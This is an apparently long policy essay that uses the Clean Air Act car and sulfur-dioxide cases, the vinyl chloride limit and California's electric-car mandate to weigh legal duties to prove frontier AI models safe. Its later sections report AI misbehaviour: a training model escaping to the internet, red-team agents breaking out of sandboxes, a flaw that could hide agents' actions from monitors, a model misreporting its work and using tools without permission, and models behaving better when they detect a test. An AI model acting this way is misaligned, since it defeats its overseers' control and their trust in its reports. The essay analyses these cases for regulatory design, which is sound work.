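Union Electric, which supplied power to St Louis, had three coal-fired plants that were subject to Missouri's limits on sulfur dioxide. Missouri had written the limits to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the EPA had approved them. The state gave the company one-year exemptions. In 1974, the EPA told the company that its plants were breaking the limits. Union Electric went to court and argued that economic and technological difficulties made compliance impossible.

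In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress had meant claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to the EPA's decision on whether to approve a state's plan. A plan had to bring the air up to the national health standard within three years, whether or not anyone knew how to do it. The Court said in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, since a polluter can always shut down. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, had warned that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", and a Senate committee had said that existing polluters should meet the standard or close.

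So a legislature in the United States can require something that nobody yet knows how to do. But the ruling interprets one part of one statute. Other parts of the same Act told the EPA to consider cost and available technology, and the Court did not decide whether the Constitution entitles a company to argue impossibility before a judge at some stage. The Act was also more forgiving than the footnote suggests. A state could exempt a plant if the region still met the national standards. Otherwise, a governor could ask for a two-year extension, or a one-year postponement for a plant essential to national security or public health. In *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, Kramer nonetheless calls the strategy "all-or-nothing" and asks whether Congress retreated from it a year after the Court's decision.

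### The 90% cut in car emissions

The same Act set a much better-known target for cars. Pollution controls had developed slowly, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay these controls. In 1970 Congress therefore wrote numerical limits into the law. Emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1975 models had to be at least 90% below the levels allowed for 1970 models. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was to follow in 1976.

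Carmakers said this was impossible. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, as saying the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The manufacturers' association testified that its members would have to shut down.

Congress had allowed for the possibility that they were right. The EPA could suspend the 1975 standards for one year if this was essential to the public interest and the manufacturer had made every effort in good faith and shown that the technology was not available. A National Academy of Sciences study and any other information also had to be consistent with that conclusion. Five manufacturers applied, and in May 1972 the EPA turned them all down.

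Four of them sued, and the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) shows how thin the evidence was. The EPA had data on about 500 test cars, of which one had met both limits. None had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which the limits applied. The Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was not available at that time. The EPA relied instead on a prediction:

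emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

One Chrysler car emitted 1.51 grams of carbon monoxide per mile at 4,000 miles. Multiplying that by a deterioration factor of 1.5 gave a prediction of about 2.3 grams, well within the limit of 3.4. The prediction assumed that petrol would contain very little lead, that drivers would keep up the maintenance, and that the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases, would be replaced once. General Motors had not tested the converter that the EPA preferred, so the agency took results from GM cars with no converter and used mostly Ford's tests to estimate how they would do with one.

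The court rejected the industry's argument that only existing technology counted as available. The EPA could rely on a forecast, but it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable, since one must distinguish "between prediction and prophecy". The manufacturers had to produce their test data, after which the EPA bore the burden of defending its forecast.

The judges also compared the harm from the two mistakes the EPA could make. Wrongly refusing to suspend the standard could disrupt an industry on which 28% of the country's non-farm workers depended, while wrongly suspending it would lose a year of fairly modest environmental gains. They worried that the EPA would refuse now and then relax the standard at the last minute for whichever company had fallen behind. That would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead, because cars with better emission controls performed worse on the road.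 The court sent the decision back to the EPA.

A court weighing the same mistakes for a frontier model might reach the opposite conclusion, because wrongly suspending the requirement could allow a catastrophe. But the point about the leader also applies to AI, since a company that spends heavily on safety evidence loses money if the regulator later waives the requirement for everyone.

All the manufacturers still maintained that converters were not ready when the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, suspended the 1975 standards on 11 April 1973. His decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), also set interim limits, which in California were strict enough to require converters on every new passenger car. California accounted for about 10% of national sales, so the companies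 would learn to mass-produce converters before they were needed nationwide. Ruckelshaus expected that most models sold elsewhere could meet their limits without converters.

Almost all manufacturers fitted converters in 1975, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board. About two years after calling the technology unavailable, the industry was using it nearly everywhere. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA had helped by requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters. The industry took much longer to meet the full targets.

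| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Target from the 1970 Act | 0.41, by 1975 | 3.4, by 1975 | 0.4, by 1976 |
| Eventual requirement | 0.41, by 1980 | 3.4, by 1981 | 1.0, by 1981 |

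The later dates come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The hydrocarbon target was five years late and the carbon monoxide target six. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide target to two and a half times the original figure, and the industry had until 1981 to meet it. The White House (1975) reported that the converters produced sulfuric acid, and President Ford asked Congress to keep the limits then in force through the 1981 models.

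The manufacturers could not meet the targets by 1975, as they had said, but the law did not end car production despite their warnings. Even the national interim limits for 1975 required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions about 83% below those of a car with no controls. According to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), cars today are 99% cleaner than those of 1970. Converters would probably have arrived later if Congress had waited for the industry to agree that the targets were achievable.

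### A workplace gas and an electric car

The limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, came even faster. By early 1974, workers at PVC plants were dying of a rare liver cancer. The Environmental Law Reporter (1975) reports that the industry already had confidential evidence of cancer in rats and did not notify the government's workplace health institute for six months. In April 1974, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted exposure from 200 parts per million to 50. Four days later, a laboratory reported tumours in mice at 50 parts per million. OSHA then set a permanent limit of 1 part per million.

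An industry statement, quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, warned that if OSHA eliminated all exposure to vinyl chloride, "a valuable industry may disappear". Plastics companies sued, and in January 1975 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's exposure limit, which protected 6,500 workers. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, the court strongly emphasized the danger and discussed "almost cursorily" whether companies could comply. PVC manufacturing survived. A congressional agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, later compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened, and Cry Wolf Project (1995) reports that compliance was far cheaper than opponents had predicted.

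The Cry Wolf Project collects industry predictions that proved wrong, so its examples cannot show how often such predictions prove right. One about a California rule was largely right. In 1990 the state ordered the largest car companies to make a small but rising share of their sales zero-emission vehicles, starting with 2% in 1998. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review of the research, calls the rule "a good example of overreach". The companies could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, and the state scaled the mandate back. The mandate led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but not much new vehicle development. Electric cars eventually succeeded, but long after the original deadline.

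Compliance with the mandate was easy to check, since a battery-powered car has no exhaust pipe. The companies failed because they lacked a good enough battery, which suggests that a forcing rule needs more than measurable compliance to work.

### What made forcing work

Hart lists twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond to environmental regulation by innovating, and warns that no combination guarantees it. One is that at least some companies can see a promising way to comply. In 1972 the car industry had experimental converters, and a new supplier, Johnson Matthey, brought the device to market. In 1990 no battery looked close to good enough for electric cars. When governments restricted the gases that damaged the ozone layer, chemical companies had a clear way forward because they thought they could develop replacements to put into existing air conditioners.

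Another condition is that companies believe the regulator will enforce the rule. At about the same time as the emission standards, the same car companies faced a technology-forcing rule on safety. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered them to protect people in front seats by mid-1973 with devices, such as airbags, that worked without any action by the passenger. The rule went through repeated changes and, experts argue, did not achieve its goals. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference partly to the safety agency's power to postpone its own deadlines, whereas long delays to the emission standards needed an Act of Congress. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects differences between the technologies in complexity and in how closely suppliers and car companies had to cooperate.

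Companies also differed in how strongly they believed the law would be enforced. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a suggestion that Chrysler may have held back from emissions research because it expected the government not to enforce the Act, while Ford and General Motors invested heavily. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer that thinks the next government will repeal a safety duty will spend its money on lobbying. A developer could reasonably expect repeal in the United States, which has so far preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies.

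Public money can help too. When the 1970 Act led power companies to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke, the EPA helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs. The industry had predicted bankruptcies, but Hart reports that scrubbers proved inexpensive and that this research was vital to lowering their cost.

Frontier developers meet several of Hart's other conditions. They compete with one another, spend heavily on research and can expect compliance to be expensive. Whether they can see a way to comply depends on what evidence the law requires.

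### The missing measure

The rules for cars and vinyl chloride could be checked with existing tests. When the EPA set limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1971, it prescribed the test procedure the same day. Chemists could already measure vinyl chloride in factory air. The companies had to invent ways to lower levels they could already measure. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe, or how to tell whether it has hidden goals, so a law would have to force the invention of the methods of measurement.

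A car company wanted a catalytic converter that worked, because the EPA would test the car. An AI developer required to buy a safety evaluation would be buying the test itself, and would do better commercially with an easy one. The requirement might therefore create a large market for evaluations that consistently find no problems. To avoid this, the regulator would have to choose the tests or at least judge them, which takes expertise that few governments have.

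Even an official test can give a misleading result. Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its emissions during it. Hart treats this as innovation to evade regulation. An engineer at Volkswagen had to decide to cheat, but an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test could produce the same misleading result without anyone at the company intending it.

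Cars do differ from AI, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because measurement was also poor in 1972. Companies had tested cars by different procedures and often did not specify the fuel. They seldom repeated a test, even when the result departed from the trend. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats the EPA's hearings between 1972 and 1975 as a way for a regulator to produce knowledge for itself and others. Evaluations of frontier models have similar faults today. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how the testers scored cheating. A law could make developers use one scoring rule, but that would not ensure that the rule measured danger.

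The 1962 drug law is a closer precedent than the car standards for harms caused by human misuse, because it forced companies to produce evidence by a method that already existed, just as uplift trials exist now. It is a poor precedent for hidden goals. Doctors in 1962 could see whether a patient had recovered, and researchers needed only a fair comparison. Researchers today have no equivalent way to observe whether a model's good behaviour is sincere.

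### What a company's own policy did

Anthropic has already tried forcing on a small scale. Its Responsible Scaling Policy made certain safeguards a condition of training or launching new models, which the company hoped would act as "an internal forcing function." Anthropic reports that, to comply, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies have since built similar ones.

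Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, describes in more detail how this happened. Researchers prioritized classifiers that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners hosting the model used them too. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard also knew that they would have to explain the change in the next published report.

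He thinks Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy. That is an insider's judgment, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, the case resembles the converter because the goal was demanding, a plausible technique existed, and the company could measure how often attackers got through.

The policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But Karnofsky worries that it also led the company to neglect ordinary security improvements. Staff disagreed about whether the goal was to stop an employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available.

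The policy's later goals did not lead to a comparable effort. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protecting the company's most capable models against government-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing development or coming close to it. The choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

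He also says the unreachable goals affected the company's assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could force a pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wishes the pressure had not existed. His testimony is worth taking seriously because it is unflattering to the company, although it also supports a change he wanted.

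He concludes from this that a forcing goal should be ambitious but achievable. A runner, he says, will finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He adds that the goal should be clearly beneficial, so that it does not draw effort away from something better. Anthropic's new goals follow this rule. One is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them.

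The obvious reply is that a voluntary policy is weak evidence of what a law could do. Anthropic could rewrite its goals when they became inconvenient, while car companies all faced the same deadline and none could amend the Clean Air Act. Anthropic's unreachable goals may therefore have failed because the company was acting alone, which a law would change. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He objects to one company binding itself, but if political will surged, he would want governments to enforce a system modelled on the FDA's, in which developers have to make the case that risks are low.

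A law would not remove the pressure on assessments, however. A developer that could lose the right to release a model has at least as much reason to reach a convenient conclusion as one that would only be breaking its own policy. But a law can give the decision to someone else. In the car case, manufacturers had to submit their data, the Academy did its own study, and the EPA decided.

The history of regulation supports Karnofsky's rule only in part. Muskie based the clean air deadlines on what health required, much as Anthropic had set its old goals. Carmakers could not meet their targets on time, but the targets still worked because companies had a technique to improve and the government could grant extra time without abandoning the goal. California's zero-emission mandate fits Karnofsky's rule better. The cases suggest that a target can work even if companies cannot meet it by the deadline,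 provided they can already see how they might approach it. State-proof security and a guarantee against hidden goals do not meet that condition today.

Karnofsky also observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. The laws passed so far in California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic and others were already doing. Such laws spread good practice, but on their own they are unlikely to produce new methods.

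### What a rule could require now

A rule that applied the lessons from cars would set targets for the quality of the evidence and give developers a fixed time to meet them. For misuse, it could require an uplift trial of a stated size for each harm the regulator names, with a plan published in advance. Since such trials have lagged behind new models, the rule would also have to reward speed, for example by letting a developer release a much more capable model only after the results of the previous trial have been reported. Companies would then have a strong reason to learn to run good trials in weeks.

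A law could require developers to measure how well their safeguards withstand attack, with the regulator hiring the attackers. The developer would report how many hours skilled people needed to get dangerous help from the model despite its refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. These would be tested together because they may share weaknesses. The regulator could raise the required number of hours each year, much as emission limits have tightened over time.

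Hidden goals are harder, but a regulator could at least force progress on detection. Much as Wasil and colleagues proposed, it could train a set of models, give some of them concealed objectives, and ask each developer to identify those models within a month. Researchers have already run small exercises like this. If a developer found all 30 of 30 planted objectives, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 10%, at 95% confidence. Companies could compete to improve that figure, but it would apply only to objectives like the planted ones. A goal that arises by accident in training may be better hidden or take an unfamiliar form, so passing would show that a developer's tools work on known examples, not that its own model is safe.

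The rule would also need something like the 1970 Act's one-year suspension. A developer could apply for extra time if it handed over all its data and showed that it had tried in good faith and that no adequate method existed. An independent scientific body would study the same question. The regulator would have to decide early to avoid punishing the company that had invested most. During the suspension, the developer could offer the model only to a limited group, much as Ruckelshaus planned to introduce converters in California first. Because an AI model can do damage before release, the suspension should also require tested containment and monitoring inside the company.

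Governments could speed this up by paying for some of the research, as the EPA did with scrubbers. Shared laboratories for uplift trials and a public stock of models with planted flaws would help every developer, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. All of this is possible now and would probably improve the evidence considerably within a few years. But it would not give a regulator good grounds to believe that a model able to deceive its testers is safe. No deadline in the car or chemical cases forced companies to make a discovery when they had so little idea where to start.

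## Is an unmeetable safety duty a moratorium, and is that a fault?

If nobody can show that a capable model has no hidden goals, a law that requires developers to do so will stop work on such models until somebody finds a way. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the law. Some supporters agree that the law would stop the work and think it should.

### When the duty stops work

Let *r* be the true risk from a model over the period that a safety claim covers, *t* the legal threshold, and *u* the lowest upper limit on *r* that the developer can defend. The duty stops the developer whenever *u* > *t*, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* < *t* < *u*, the duty blocks a model that is safe enough because its developer cannot prove it. The duty can also allow a dangerous model if the developer's evidence is misleading, so that *u* < *t* < *r*.

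The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer wants to offer a model to the public for a year, and the harm in question is that someone uses it to make a known biological weapon and kills thousands. The developer expects 200 people to make a serious attempt. Expert testers have tried 300 times to get dangerous help from the model and have failed every time, so by the rule of three the safeguards let through at most about 1% of attempts. The developer argues that at most 1 in 1,000 of the people who got help would go on to cause the catastrophe. Its upper limit is therefore

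*u* = 200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The table shows what this developer would need to meet different thresholds if each test takes ten hours and the developer employs 40 testers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Clymer, Wasil and Buhl and their colleagues suggested the lower three thresholds. The table ignores differences in the periods those thresholds cover.

| Threshold | Tests needed without a failure | Further time needed |
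|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | About two weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | About seven and a half years |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 million | About 750 years |

With the same model and evidence, the developer can release immediately under the first threshold but has to wait two weeks under the second. Under the third, the model would be obsolete long before the tests were finished, so the rule works as a ban unless the developer finds a better kind of evidence. A legislature that sets the threshold is therefore also deciding whether to pass a moratorium, even if it doesn't realise this.

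More testing will not settle a dispute about one of the other numbers. If the regulator thinks 1 in 100 of the people who got help would succeed, rather than 1 in 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1 in 50 and the developer fails even the loosest threshold. Developers have no agreed way to calculate *u* for hidden goals, so a strict regulator would have to treat it as above any threshold.

### The case for stopping

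Miotti argued in 2023 that waiting for an extinction risk to materialise before intervening is useless. He also thought that developers had no reliable way to remove the danger if a test found a model dangerous. He concluded that a company should not run its next dangerous experiment unless it could show that the experiment was safe.

Miotti openly wanted a ban as well. He asked for a worldwide prohibition on training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT, except inside a single international laboratory. That laboratory could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do it safely. The duty to show safety applied to models below that limit. Today's frontier models are almost certainly far above it, so under his plan no company could have built Astra or Mythos, whatever evidence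 it offered.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. A developer acting alone could not meet either condition, any more than a Californian utility could create a way to dispose of nuclear waste. The second condition isn't about safety, so even a perfect demonstration of safety would not be enough to lift the ban.

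In both proposals, the inability to show safety is a reason to stop. The argument also needs a serious reason to think that the harm could happen. Otherwise it would justify banning novels, because nobody can show that next year's novels won't inspire a murderer.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and a regulator cannot tell whether the chance of a model causing one is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. If the regulator gives the two possibilities even odds, the overall chance is about 1 in 200, and the expected number of deaths is 50. Almost all of those expected deaths come from the 1 in 100 figure, which the evidence has failed to exclude. But if the regulator thinks the higher figure has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of deaths is about one, and the good the model could do in the meantime might easily outweigh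 that.

In 2023, supporters of a halt relied heavily on warnings from scientists and company heads. They now have much better evidence for some harms, including Anthropic's judgment that its model could help a novice make a known weapon, OpenAI's decision to class Astra as Critical, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. The evidence that AI could cause human extinction, the harm that worried Miotti most, is still mostly theoretical, so the case for stopping is easier to make on the basis of cyberattacks and known weapons.

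Critics of AI companies also apply the argument to ordinary damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the company's problem. Mowshowitz replies that some expected interference would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but that the answer might be very different if the damage could be unlimited. This seems right, and it suggests using liability for harms that a company can compensate and reserving halts for harms that it can't.

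### Should its supporters call it a ban?

In the 2023 exchange about the burden of proof, a commenter said that anyone who wanted to ban AI development should say so. This is reasonable, because legislators who vote for a ban will ask how much it will cost, how long it will last and what other countries will do. If they vote for a "demonstration of safety", they may think they are only asking companies to do some extra testing.

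A supporter of the duty can reply that it differs from a flat ban even if both stop the same work at first. A flat ban lasts until the legislature repeals it. Under the duty, a developer that finds good enough evidence can go ahead without a new law, so it has a reason to look for some. But a ban that exempts developers who prove their models safe would permit exactly the same things as a licence that only those developers can get, so the choice between those two names matters mainly for politics.

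The critic could answer that a condition for ending a halt is worth little if nobody can meet it, and that California's has gone unmet for fifty years. This is a good reason for campaigners to say plainly whether they think any developer could pass today. It doesn't show that the law would be bad, because a legislature might want a halt but prefer one that ends once the required evidence exists.

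Campaigners may not lose much support by being candid. Miotti cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. People might answer differently if asked about giving up a particular product.

At least one politician has proposed an explicit ban rather than a testing requirement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for 20 years in prison for anyone who develops AI superintelligence, which would treat it like illegally developing a nuclear weapon. Measurement would still be a problem, because a court would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent, and a company would want to know before training it.

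### Rivals who carry on

A halt that binds only some developers may leave the others ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace.

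A law that bound every American developer would still leave foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones, free to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

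If the lead is six to twelve months, as estimated, an eleven-day pause uses up 3% to 6% of it, and a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23%. The invented developer needed seven and a half years of testing, which is many times longer than the lead. The objection is therefore weak against a short halt but strong against a long one that binds only one country.

One answer from supporters of a long halt is an international treaty. Miotti wanted one backed by controls on exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to join, and by sanctions to persuade them. His timetable called for most of the major AI powers to sign within a year of the 2023 summit, but no such treaty exists. Supporters can also question how much a lead helps a company that cannot control what it builds. That argument works for the risk that a model acts against its developers, but it is less persuasive for misuse, because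 a foreign company's model could help a terrorist whether or not American companies had stopped.

Amodei also wants to slow down, and he thinks a larger American lead over China would make this possible. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. The extra time would let American companies be more careful, but only if they used it for safety and not to extend the lead.

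OpenAI has also complained about acting alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. They want shared standards so that the more cautious companies don't fall behind. Caution may sometimes hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model. This is only weak evidence, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and other news may have affected the price.

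### What ended OpenAI's halts

Critics also predict that regulators will give in. A regulator who blocks a product worth billions of dollars will come under pressure from the company, its customers and perhaps its own government, and may accept weak evidence as a result. The public would then get neither a halt nor a safe model. Supporters can answer that regulators face pressure under any rule, and that a regulator who has to prove danger will give in sooner, because giving in then only requires doing nothing.

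In 2026, OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times and set conditions for continuing. These cases show what evidence a developer under commercial pressure can collect in a few weeks, but not how officials would behave, because the company was acting as its own regulator.

| Halt | Duration | What OpenAI reported when it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the Hugging Face breach | It had hardened and attacked its research environments and widened its monitoring |
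| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks, until September | Better refusals, clean behavioural tests, monitoring and restricted access |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | It had repaired flaws that its own agents found, and improved monitoring and shutdown |
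| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Nothing, because the halt has not ended |

**The August halts.** After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for better security. OpenAI said the measures had come at great cost and delayed its research. The process was more like a series of separate permissions than a single halt, and a regulator could copy it.

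On the same date, OpenAI said that its largest run would wait while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". The run restarted ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the company had held the run back while it set higher standards for the training environment, and had restarted it once the new requirements were in place. The post also reported good results from behavioural tests of Astra, but not what the smaller runs had shown about the model in the large run. So the public explanation for restarting was mainly about security around the model, although OpenAI had earlier said it would gather evidence about the model itself.

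OpenAI also wrote the requirements during the halt and then judged whether it had met them. The requirements included stronger isolation and expensive monitoring, so they were not necessarily lax. But on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training reached the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI has not publicly tied that model to the restarted run.

The evidence for releasing Astra was more detailed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of requests would have had to get past further safeguards, such as classifiers. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no estimate of that risk and no numerical limit, so a regulator with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would have had no figure to compare with it.

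Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI described the changes as additions, such as stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, and released Astra under the existing framework. Still, a regulator would not normally let an applicant rewrite the standard while its application was pending.

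OpenAI's next halt began after the escape on 20 September. The model had queried a public chatbot, and InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that this leaked users' images. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. These weaknesses let the agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems, communicate across barriers and reach the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days.

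In the statement The Tribune quotes, the company concluded that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This claim is honest and fairly modest, since it would still be true if an agent could escape with some effort, or escape easily while a monitor watched. It also covers only the agents that were tested, and the training was meant to produce more capable ones. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs applies too, because tests that found flaws provide little evidence of how well the system works after the repairs.

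The claim depended on monitoring. On 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, described several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An affirmative duty would at least have required someone outside OpenAI to check the patches before training resumed.

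The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of evidence stopping a model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI plans to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Altman told CNBC that the decision was a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

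Here the tests produced evidence of a problem, so OpenAI would have had reason to hold the model back even under a rule that required someone to prove danger. The same is true of the halts that followed the July breach and the September escape. The August delay to Astra is closer to how an affirmative duty would work, because OpenAI slowed down when it had only preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's cyber capabilities.

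These cases weaken the claim that a demand for evidence must lead to an endless halt. OpenAI met its conditions within weeks, and the work probably made its systems safer, but it could meet them because it had chosen them itself. None of the evidence included a numerical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and some of it did not hold up for a month. The critics' prediction about weak evidence is therefore plausible, although an independent regulator with access to the same records might have asked for more.

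### Pause, pace or prohibit

By the end of 2026, many people in the industry were asking for something between an indefinite halt and the existing pace. Some of them signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Daniel Eth, who takes "pause" to mean stepping on the brakes, and "pace" to mean not disabling the brakes and not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Eth thinks almost all the signatories want better chatbots and medicine but don't want superintelligence in 2027. Another commenter agreed with much of this but had no idea how to do it or how to measure the speed limit.

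Amodei has tried to describe a limit on the pace of AI development that a law could enforce. In September, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety. His second essay, on 30 November, outlined legislation under which companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and authorities could block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

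One of his proposals avoids the feasibility objection. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Any developer can comply, because the wait ends on a set date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. For the same reason, it gives no assurance that the model is safe when the wait is over. Its value depends on what evaluators can learn in the meantime, and a small uplift trial might be possible in 90 days if the researchers had prepared it in advance.

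Amodei also wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is an affirmative duty only if the developer has to show the improvements, and then any doubt would mean a halt. An earlier bill that Anthropic lobbied for put the burden of proof on the government. As Tom's Hardware describes it, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release, and no other agency could order a halt. If the evidence were inconclusive, the release would presumably go ahead.

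The same difference appears in Amodei's promise about his own company. He believes AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Miotti would have the company stop until it could show that AI was safe. While nobody knows whether it is, work could continue under Amodei's rule but not under Miotti's.

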